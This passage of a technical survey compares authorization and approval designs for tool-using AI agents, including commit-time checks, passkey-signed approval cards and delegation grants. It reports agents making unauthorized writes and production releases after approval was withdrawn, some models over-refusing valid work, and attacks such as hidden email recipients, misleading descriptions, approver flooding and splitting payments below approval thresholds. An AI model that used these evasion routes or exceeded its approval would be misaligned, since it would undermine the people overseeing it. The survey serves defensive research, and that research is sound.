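With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to one millisecond, a payment could go out up to 10.002 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation, even if the supervisor withdrew the approval in the meantime. In a test with a simulated clock, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the approval ended at tick 11. The reservation still worked at tick 12 but not at tick 13.

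The same delay applies to dependencies and eligibility, which the approval service checks only when it issues the reservation. It does not apply to the resource's version, which the resource's owner checks at the time of the write. An operator who needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable or coordinate the final step across both services.

Beyond a certain point, no approval system can take an action back. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) makes this point explicit for outside providers that recognize repeated requests. If approval is withdrawn before its software records a request as submitted, the software blocks the request. A later withdrawal prevents further permissions but doesn't cancel the request, which the provider may still carry out. A "cancel approval" button for refunds should therefore show the supervisor whether the withdrawal was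 in time.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro checked a mathematical model of the design with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The main theorem is that, for any sequence of withdrawals, version changes and writes, every recorded write had a complete, valid justification in the state just before it happened. Another is that a reservation permits only the effect it names, and only once.

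The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- every write passes through the enforcement point
- the check and the write form one indivisible step
- the policy correctly expresses what counts as authorized
- services' clocks stay within the stated bound

The result about pooled approvals also assumes that issuers are honest, identifiers are unique and nobody can forge a part. Because it relies on comparing version numbers, it assumes that a resource never returns to an earlier version number.

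Lean also verified examples of what goes wrong without some of these conditions. For instance, an enforcement point can follow a policy perfectly and still allow a forbidden write if the policy omits an important fact. If the shop's policy ignored replacements, it would permit the refund at noon.

The proofs cover the model, not the Python services that implement it. They leave out crash recovery, policy changes, and the loss of the record of used nonces. The two prototypes with separate approval and resource services don't meet the assumption about honest issuers, so the theorem that rules out pooled approvals doesn't apply to them.

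### Whether agents notice

Software checks would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models on 18 tasks. The prompt told each model to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent first tried to prepare or write the change, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent then received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a status tool it could consult.

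The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorized change when nothing blocked it. Each condition had 36 runs, but Claude Fable 5's counts leave out runs that Anthropic's API refused under its cybersecurity category.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
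| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

When the agents received no signal, they could still have detected 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. GPT completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authorization, and Gemma completed 13. For the other 22 changes, an agent that finished the task had no way to detect that it was breaking the rule.

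Notices worked well if they arrived in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the write together with the preparation, before it could read the notice. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which nearly always used it. Giving an agent a way to check is therefore much less reliable than telling it about the change, but even a notice can't help if approval is withdrawn after the agent last reads new information.

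Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, each model saw whether a required fact was still valid and had to commit or stop. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 runs with an invalid fact. GPT went ahead in only 4 of those runs, but it also stopped in all 54 runs where everything was valid. A prompt that makes a model stop more often may therefore also prevent legitimate work.

In the service study, the protected enforcement point let no unauthorized changes through, which follows from the design because enforcement and scoring used the same rule. The agents' next actions are more informative. In 42 protected cases, an agent could recover, for example by refreshing a fact or completing a missing step. GPT recovered in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's other 13 cases were all API refusals.

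The explanation an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 5.2% when they were told that a required condition had failed and were given the current state, and to 1.6% when they were also told which condition. The enforcement point still has to block the remaining retries.

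Standard measures of task success can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro ran three retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the account's authorization just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all 12 runs. The official scorer still gave each run full credit because it checks only the final database.

### Publishing code after a withdrawal

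Another experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and published the results through a release service outside its sandbox. After the agent had read its approval to publish to production, the service withdrew the approval without notifying the agent.

When the release service checked only the state of the code repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval in the same step as the publication, none of the 12 withdrawn approvals led to a production release, and all 12 runs with a current approval succeeded. The code passed its tests even in the unauthorized releases, so the tests could not have revealed the problem.

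None of these agents checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to a separate staging site in 11 runs and stopped in one. This was permitted because staging had its own approval and the instructions told the agents to use staging if they lost access to production. Santos-Grueiro obtained little evidence about Qwen and Gemma, which published in only 2 of 32 runs and often reached an execution limit.

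### LangChain's pause for approval

LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause before a tool runs and wait for a person to approve the call. It shows the relevant state when the model requests the call, but doesn't check that state again when the person responds. If someone edits a ticket during the pause, LangChain can make a change that the approval no longer covers.

Santos-Grueiro tested five such changes with each of the five models. In 23 of the 25 runs, the agent reached the point where the change took place. LangChain then executed all 28 waiting writes, none of which was still authorized. In the matching runs with CommitGate, the adapter blocked all 28. A better model couldn't have prevented the failures, because the model isn't called between the person's approval and the write.

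The four models other than Qwen recovered well. In all 20 of their protected runs, they reread the ticket after the refusal. They then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In one case, each model proposed two writes to a ticket in the same message, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8. LangChain still executed the second write in all five runs, while the protected setup refused it. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket and obtained new approval for the second write.

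Whether this refusal is useful depends on what the first write changed. If it only added a note, the approval for a refund could reasonably remain valid. The policy in these tests bound each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so even a change to an unread field caused four refusals for Qwen and three for every other model. A narrower policy could avoid some of these refusals, but someone would have to decide which fields matter.

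### Time and contention

To measure the delay CommitGate adds, Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler authorizer that used the same evidence, rules and reservations. CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, depending on the setup. The whole process typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds with CommitGate, and the two designs differed by less than one millisecond on average. Most of the time went into issuing and using the reservation, which both designs have to do.

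Competition for one resource causes many more failures. When sixteen requests targeted the same record, only one succeeded, a success rate of 6.25%. All sixteen had permission to change the same version of the record, and the first write replaced it. The simpler authorizer had the same success rate, so the version rule caused the failures, not CommitGate. Longer reservations can't help because the old version never becomes current again. For the shop, sixteen refunds on separate tickets need not interfere with each other, but sixteen changes to one ticket would each need current evidence and perhaps a new approval.

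With separate targets, the reservation's lifetime mattered more. With a 100-millisecond lifetime, about 96% of requests succeeded when each worker ran in its own process. When all sixteen workers shared one process, the median wait before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, so almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired before it could be used. A developer therefore has to measure these delays before choosing a lifetime, because valid actions fail if it is too short and withdrawn approvals keep working if it is too long.

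### Limits of the evidence

The experiments don't estimate how often approvals lapse in ordinary use. The service study used synthetic tasks and ran each one once per condition, and the OpenHands experiment used only two coding tasks. Santos-Grueiro also wrote the authorization policies, so an enforcement point and the program that scored it could share a mistake. Fable's results in the service study cover only the runs its provider answered, which varied by task.

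*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Shu reimplemented the commit-time check and ran it on attacks from the test suite of another system, CONTINUITY. The reimplementation let through 44.5% of the invalid effects, compared with 25% for Shu's own design and none for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and enforcement point, and that the suite also tests rules about where data came from and how software transformed it. This is a reasonable objection to treating 44.5% as CommitGate's failure rate, but the result illustrates how much the protection depends on the facts a policy includes.

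The reservation tests also have gaps. In the runs with separate services, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during a reservation's lifetime only with the simulated clock, and did not test outages of the approval service or recovery after failures across several machines.

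## Agent Step-Up: showing the approver the exact action

Rechecking an approval just before an action runs can confirm that the supervisor hasn't withdrawn it, but not that the supervisor knew what it covered. People approve what they read on a screen, and many agents write that text themselves. *Presentation Binding* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of a screen that shows an invoice for $1.00 while the approver's key signs a transfer of $82,000. The signature is valid, so every later check passes.

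Kodathala and colleagues built their approval gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), to address this problem. The name comes from step-up authentication, in which a service such as a bank asks for extra proof of identity only when a transaction is risky. In July, *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) described an earlier gateway that verifies who sent each message and which tools that person may use. ASU adds a step in which a person approves one specific action.

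### An email with a hidden recipient

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an outside address. Its description of the email is truthful except that it omits the blind copy.

| | The agent's description | ASU's card |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The boss | The boss and the outside address |
| Warning | None | The email has two recipients |
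| Arguments | Those the agent mentions | All of them, including the blind copy |
| Agent's own text | The whole description | A separate box marked as untrusted |

Fifteen language models acting as approvers saw both versions, along with the user's request. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. One model's stated reason for approving was "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the description. Binding can't block the email once it is approved, because the approved record already contains the blind copy.

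The same problem affects prompts that a tool server writes. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question. In tests of MCP's Python kit, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after an "accept". MCP's specification already tells developers to handle sensitive requests through a separate web address.

### From tool call to signature

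ASU uses passkeys, which many websites accept instead of passwords. A passkey consists of a private key that stays on the user's device and a public key that the website stores. To sign someone in, the website sends a value called a challenge, and the device signs it. ASU puts the action digest into the challenge, so the signature also covers the action.

An approval takes six steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call and, optionally, an explanation.
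2. The gateway turns the call into an action record, which the paper calls an effect descriptor, and computes its digest. A policy then determines whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.
3. If the user has to decide, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
4. The user opens a page on their phone. The gateway serves this page directly and builds the card from the stored record.
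5. The user approves, and the phone signs the challenge. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored action.

If the agent sends different arguments in the last step, their digest doesn't match and nothing runs. The agent never receives the card or the challenge, and it has no access to the phone. When another service has to perform the action, the gateway can issue a short-lived, single-use token containing the digest.

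The challenge is

c = H(JCS({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest})).

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `tag` | A fixed label that identifies the signature as an ASU approval |
| `digest` | The action digest |
| `approval_id` | The identifier of this pending approval |
| `nonce` | A fresh value |
| `grant_digest` | The digest of a standing grant, or null if the user approves only this action |

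The fields have names because joining only the values could be ambiguous. For example, "12" followed by "3" gives the same text as "1" followed by "23", so two different approvals might share a challenge.

Receipts are signed, unlike the approvals in the audited runtimes, so anyone with the user's public key can verify them. A company could therefore prove which record the supervisor's phone signed. The gateway typically takes 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, so nearly all the delay comes from the person reading the card.

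### What the card shows

A card built from the right record can still mislead if it displays the record badly. ASU's card follows six rules:

- It shows each value's type and puts text in quotation marks, so that the word "true" and the logical value true look different.
- It makes invisible characters visible, replaces long runs of blanks with a count, and shortens long values with a warning and a button to expand them.
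- It lists the arguments in their own section, with the prefix `arg.` before each name. An argument that the agent named "Target" therefore can't pass for one of the card's own labels.
- It puts every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and flags recipients that are new.
- It warns the user when a command passes code directly to an interpreter.
- It keeps the agent's explanation closed until the user opens it, and marks it as untrusted.

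Together, these rules are meant to ensure that two different records never produce the same card. AP2's sample screen lacks this property because two payees can look the same on it. Even a unique card doesn't show what a long script will do.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a web browser. The browser builds the card from the web action that will run, refuses the action by default, and checks at execution that the action still matches the card. The card appears on the same machine as the agent, without a signature from a second device.

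### When the user allows similar actions

A user who expects several similar requests can tick "allow similar" on the card. The gateway then builds a standing grant from the approved record and includes the grant's digest in the challenge, so the phone's signature also covers the grant's limits.

A grant can leave only two kinds of field open: an amount, up to a maximum, and free text, up to a maximum length. Unlike in OpenClaw's early grants, any field the grant doesn't explicitly open stays as the user approved it, so recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses are always fixed. The grant covers one tool in one session, and it limits the number of uses, the total amount and the time.

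After approving a refund of 12.00 to Customer A, a supervisor could use a grant to allow further refunds to that account only. Free text is harder to limit. A grant for status emails to a colleague fixes the recipient and message length, but the agent could still put confidential information in the next email.

A separate limit applies to the total across actions. Under the default policy, the user must approve again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions. No grant can replace this approval.

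### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues modeled ASU in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove security properties of a protocol and looks for attacks that break them. In the model, the agent chooses every call and explanation, reads everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. The researchers stated 53 properties of ASU and several weaker designs, including some they expected to be false. Tamarin gave the expected answer for all 53.

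The main result is that an action runs under an approval only if the user approved that action first. A similar result covers grants. Both depend on three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The approver decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation | The user reads "send 5 to Alice" and approves a payment of 500 to someone else |
| Enrollment is closed, so only the phone's owner can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls |
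| The page showing the card is honest | The page shows one action while the phone signs another |

ASU enforces the second hypothesis by requiring a one-time code, delivered outside the agent's channels, to register the first passkey. The third is harder to guarantee because phones sign challenges without displaying them. The agent can't change the approval page, but someone who controlled the gateway's web server could, which would recreate Schrock's example of the $1.00 invoice.

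Each approval leads to at most one execution, even if all three hypotheses are false. If enrollment is closed, a valid receipt proves that the user's passkey signed that exact record, even if the page was dishonest. The receipt doesn't prove that the user saw the record, so in a dispute it is weaker evidence of consent than it may appear.

The model leaves out the free text in grants. It also can't establish the first hypothesis, because whether people decide from the card is a question about behavior.

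### Tests with simulated approvers

The experiments compared ASU with weaker designs running on the same gateway. One set had 27,108 trials with scripted attacks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a simulated record of payments, messages and files showed its effect.

The approvers in these trials were programs. One compared everything on the card with the action that the user's task required, more thoroughly than any person would. Another checked only the main fields and missed differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a change before the @ sign in an email address. Others simulated people who sometimes approve without reading, become less careful after many prompts, or believe whatever the agent writes.

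Binding worked as expected against changes made after approval. When an approval covered only the session or the run, attackers could always change the arguments, reuse the approval, extend a grant to a new recipient or redirect an approved file link. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU with the approver that read the main fields.

The researchers also replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected task from AgentDojo. In each one, the agent requested the injected action but described the action the user wanted. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

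| What the approver sees | Approver compares it with the task | Approver trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| ASU's card with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| ASU's card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The drop from 0.54 to 0.03 is large, but the 609 combinations use only 26 different injected tasks, so the true rate for ASU could be as high as 0.11 at the 95% confidence level. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page.

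Showing only the payee and the amount worked fairly well here. But with the approver that read only the main fields, 20% of attacks succeeded even when the agent described its actions honestly, compared with 6% for the full card. The short display did worse because it leaves out details such as an email's text and extra recipients.

### Where ASU did not help

For an approver who trusts the agent's words, ASU let through 54% of the attacks, the same as the agent's description alone, because its card still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. A company that isn't confident its staff will ignore the explanation should probably leave it out, although reviewers may then find unusual but legitimate actions harder to understand.

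The phone made no measurable difference. The researchers tested a version that showed the same card on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. It matched ASU in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 comparisons with scripted attacks. The other three differed because this version didn't offer "allow similar". However, none of the attacks took control of the machine's display, which is when a separate phone should matter most. The reasons to use a phone are therefore that risk and the signed receipt, rather than the measured results.

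Whether grants helped depended on how carefully the approver read. When an agent tried to email a new recipient under an existing grant, ASU reduced the success rate from 0.20 to 0 for the approver that read the main fields. It raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for the approver that sometimes approved without reading, because a grant approved carelessly also covers later actions.

Flooding the approver with requests also remained a problem. ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, limits a session to six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. Against the approver that read the main fields, these limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to 45–60%, depending on the policy. Flooding still worked because the limits reduce the number of requests, but the approver can make a mistake on any that remain.

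Asking less often also has risks. In a simulation of approvers who tire, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about every action and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but most of those attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire, so the results don't show which policy is best.

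An approval screen can't stop an action that the policy allows without approval. In one scenario, an agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This always worked unless the policy also limited the total.

The experiments used simulated approvers with assumed error rates, not human subjects, and Kodathala and colleagues make no claim about how often people catch these attacks. The figure of 0.03 therefore indicates what a careful reader could achieve with the card. Studies of people are a better guide to how many readers are careful.

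### How people handle approval prompts

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report the closest human test comparing a description with the exact action. They assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
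|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people the exact arguments seems to help, but they still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. Many of these requests looked acceptable on their own. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. ASU's card would show the correct file and recipient, but not that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

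The fourth screen connects the two steps by explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log was uncertain because only 20 people saw each screen. It also didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, the fourth screen and the log each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

People also approve actions that go beyond the agent's assigned tasks when the prompt describes those actions clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these extra actions.

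Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. For example, every participant in this group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and the call could have been welcome. That explanation seems less likely for the 17 of 23 who let the agent read private messages.

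**Fatigue.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic used the results to support replacing most prompts with a model. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on ASU's first hypothesis, because most testers approved a dangerous command that was shown on the screen.

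In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. People also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object to some kinds of request. But about 43% of command-line users have created rules that let Claude Code run an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. These standing grants are much broader than ASU's.

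*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. About 32% check the file a request names and 25% focus on the command or title, which supports ASU's choice to put every target in the title. 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a card that makes such actions obvious could get more attention.

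Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a prompt may show the exact command `python3 setup.py` without showing what the script will do.

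Careful people can miss problems too. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find.

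### Models as approvers

Some agents already use a model instead of a person to approve actions, and a model doesn't get tired. Kodathala and colleagues tested the 15 models from the email example on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card, and every model did better with the card.

How much the card helped depended on the attack. The models never caught a hidden recipient from the agent's description alone, because it contained no sign of one. They caught 96% of web addresses with look-alike letters without the card, because the description repeated the suspicious address. With the card, they did worst when an attacker had replaced a value with a plausible one, catching 88% of those cases.

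The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while they refused none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders instead of real message texts. The models objected to sending a placeholder rather than the report. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The flaw doesn't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 0.92 if attack refusals that mentioned a placeholder were all counted as misses.

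When the models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. These models therefore came closer to satisfying ASU's first hypothesis than Anthropic's human testers did, at least on short, hand-written examples.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier Anthropic uses as an approver. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own text, so the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. It also doesn't read tool results, where injected instructions usually appear. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

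On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

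## How the designs compare and what they cost

The eight designs in this table all tie permission to a recorded action, but they differ in who decides, how long a decision lasts and what a company has to trust.

| Design | What it binds | Who validates | Where the check happens | Single use | Revocation | What must be trusted | Specified, built or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Order, amount, payee, payment method | The user, or limits the user signed | Merchant, wallet, payment companies | The agent's duty; wallets may enforce it | Expiry | Approval screen, signing keys | Specified, with sample code that others tested |
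| Faramesh | Standard record of the action | Policy, sometimes with a person's answer | Just before execution | Optional | Operator can revoke before use | Canonicalization code, policy | Prototype, tested by its author |
| Das drafts | Arguments, tool, destination, policy versions | Rules, which can use a person's decision | Just before the tool call | Yes | Version numbers must still match | Validator, risk and source labels | Specified, with a small tested program |
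| ADR 0030 | Every field of the action record | People, in stages | Toolkit, at execution | Yes | Approval must be current at use | Host's screen and approval channel | Built, and tested by others |
| CXI | Protected fields, exact effect, permission to call | Rules and effect validators | Gate in front of the tool | Yes | Expiry | Field policies, provenance, validators | Built, and tested by its author |
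| Durable ledger (CapLease) | User, operation, arguments, target, one confirmation | A separate authority check | Ledger, before the call | Up to the approved number of runs | Until a worker claims the slot | Ledger history, tool labels | Built, and tested by its authors |
| Commit-time authorization | Exact effect and the facts behind its approval | Approvers and the owners of those facts | Same step as the write | Only if the policy requires it | Immediate, or delayed by a reservation | Issuers, policy, enforcement point | Built and tested, with a proved model |
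| ASU | Every argument | A person reading a card | Gateway that runs the stored action | Yes | Expiry | Gateway, its web page, the phone | Built, tested with simulated approvers, with a proved model |

Several of these designs do different jobs, so a company could combine them. Xu and colleagues built CapLease to take over after another component has authorized a call, and ASU could supply the approval that CapLease then counts. This counting would also fill a gap in commit-time authorization. Santos-Grueiro notes that commit-time authorization doesn't use up an ordinary approval unless the policy declares it single-use. Without that declaration, the shop could refund 12.00 twice on one approval, unless the first payment changed a fact that the policy checks.

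### Exact approvals and bounded grants

The designs differ most in how much one approval covers. ADR 0030 has no standing grants, so each approval covers one exact action. AP2's open mandates let the agent choose within limits. With an exact approval, someone can check the amount and payee before the money moves. But users often can't name the exact actions in advance. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may find a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results, so its plan is incomplete when the user hands over the task. A broader grant allows for this, but it also permits actions that nobody has reviewed.

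Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, rely entirely on bounded grants. Their system is for agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. A grant is

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the agent that holds it, p is the purpose, L is the kinds of data the agent may carry, O is the operations it may perform, and S is the destinations it may use. The number d limits further handovers, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

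Before an agent moves any data, a monitor outside the model compares the actor, purpose, data, operation and destination with the grant. It also confirms that nobody has revoked the grant or any earlier grant it came from. When an agent delegates, the new grant can narrow these limits but can't widen them.

In the paper's example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent gives the formatting to a second agent. The second agent's grant covers the confidential clauses and two operations, and the only destination it allows is the reply to the user. If text planted in the contract leads that agent to try sending to an outside address, the monitor blocks the attempt because the address isn't in the grant.

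In 45 multi-turn runs with attacks, DelegateGuard reduced the share that leaked data from 84.4% to 20%. The agents also completed all 45 matching runs without attacks. All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the permitted destination was a comment that outsiders could read.

DelegateGuard and a plain list of allowed destinations each let through three leaks in a separate set of 26 attacks. In ten further cases, an agent acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list permitted them. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak among the 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

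Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leaks result from the check's design, not a bug in their software. A check that ignores a message's content and volume can't permit a harmless comment and block one that contains a secret if both have the same sender, purpose, data labels and destination.

The amount of a refund is content in this sense. A DelegateGuard grant for Customer A's refund could name the refund operation and her account, which would block a payment to anyone else. But it would treat 12.00 and 1,200.00 alike, and because it doesn't count uses, it would let the refund run twice. A developer could add an amount limit and a count, just as the paper suggests adding an expiry time. The result would closely resemble one of AP2's open mandates.

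### A hundred refunds

Suppose the shop handles a hundred refund tickets in a day, each from a different customer, and owes each customer less than 50.00. For each design, the table shows what the agent could do on Customer A's ticket and how many decisions people would have to make.

| Approach | What the agent could do | Decisions for 100 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Session-wide "yes" | Pay any amount to any account, repeatedly | 1 |
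| One DelegateGuard grant for all the tickets | Pay any amount to any of the 100 accounts, repeatedly | 1 |
| A DelegateGuard grant for each ticket | Pay any amount to Customer A, repeatedly | 100, or 1 if a company rule issues the grants |
| One grant in AP2's style, with a limit per payment and a total | Pay up to 50.00 to any of the 100 accounts, within the total | 1 |
| ASU, with a person approving each refund | Pay 12.00 to Customer A, once | 100 |
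| Exact permission, with a rule that compares the refund with the order | Pay 12.00 to Customer A, once | 1 for the rule, plus each refund it sends to a supervisor |

ASU's "allow similar" option wouldn't reduce the hundred, because it fixes the account and every refund here goes to a different one.

The last row shows that exact permission doesn't require a human decision every time. A rule can validate each refund, and the issuer can still create permission for that refund alone. Commit-time authorization also accepts a standing rule such as "allow always", but according to Santos-Grueiro, the issuer must derive a separate claim for each exact effect from a recorded scope that covers the operation's full input. The disagreement is therefore much more about the validator than about what the enforcement point should check.

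Relying on a rule has its own risk, because a rule that ignores replacements makes the same mistake on every ticket that involves one. A supervisor who read each ticket might notice the mistake.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines the two kinds of approval. A person reads a plain-language version of a mandate and signs it with a passkey, and the agent can then act within it. For each action on a separate list, the person's own device shows a summary of it, and the signature covers a hash of the action's data. The receiving service checks the mandate, its expiry and any approval the action needs. If the shop listed only refunds above 30.00, supervisors would see only those refunds.

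### Routing every effect through the gate

Complete mediation is easy to require and hard to confirm. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a condition that a developer can audit. Let a be the action a gate should control, and let π be any route available to the agent. The gate fully covers the action if

∀π: π ∼ a ⇒ Governed(π, a) ∨ Denied(π),

where π ∼ a means that the route can produce an equivalent effect. In words, every route to the same effect must either go through the same authorization or be closed.

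For a refund, the routes might include the refund tool, the payment company's website, a command line with a stored key, and another agent with refund rights. Li and colleagues promise that agents can't bypass their system, SpecHarness, but only for actions that have passed this audit. On other isolated channels, SpecHarness checks the effect afterwards. That is reasonable for a file the agent can rewrite, but a refund would already have gone out.

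Listing forbidden commands is an unreliable way to close a route. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers, including an automated test of 1,709 real command denylists. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Keeping the payment key out of the agent's reach, as Das suggests, is safer because the shop then doesn't have to predict every command that could use it.

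Tran-Truong and colleagues also recommend restricting agents' outgoing network connections so that they can't contact other machines directly. For browser agents, ceLLMate, a sandbox that Rashidi and Zhou and Zhang both describe, checks the web requests the browser sends rather than the agent's clicks. A change to a website's data has to reach the site's server as a request, so checking requests covers many different buttons.

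A company can probably meet the condition for refunds, since there are few ways to move the money and most of them require a key. It is much less likely to meet the condition for every file change a coding agent makes, because almost any program the agent runs can write a file.

### Writing rules for each tool

Implementation takes little code. Santos-Grueiro's module for evaluating approvals has 227 lines and stayed the same across several services. Each of the three single-service adapters added about 100 lines to a shared base, and the LangChain integration took 187 lines.

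Knowing what the code should contain is harder than writing it. In an early version of the adapters, approvals named only a version number, so one action could use an approval meant for another. A 30-line change fixed this by signing the whole effect, but someone first had to notice the omission. Microsoft supplies sample policies with its toolkit and tells users to review and customize them.

Tran-Truong and colleagues measured what happens when the rules are wrong by keeping DelegateGuard's monitor the same and trying eleven versions of its grants and data labels. Adding one "convenience" destination outside the company let 30 of 45 attacks through. Three other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to send data, blocked every legitimate task. Several errors had no effect, including an extra operation that the agent never used. People tend to quickly notice mistakes that block work, but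 they may not notice an extra destination until someone exploits it.

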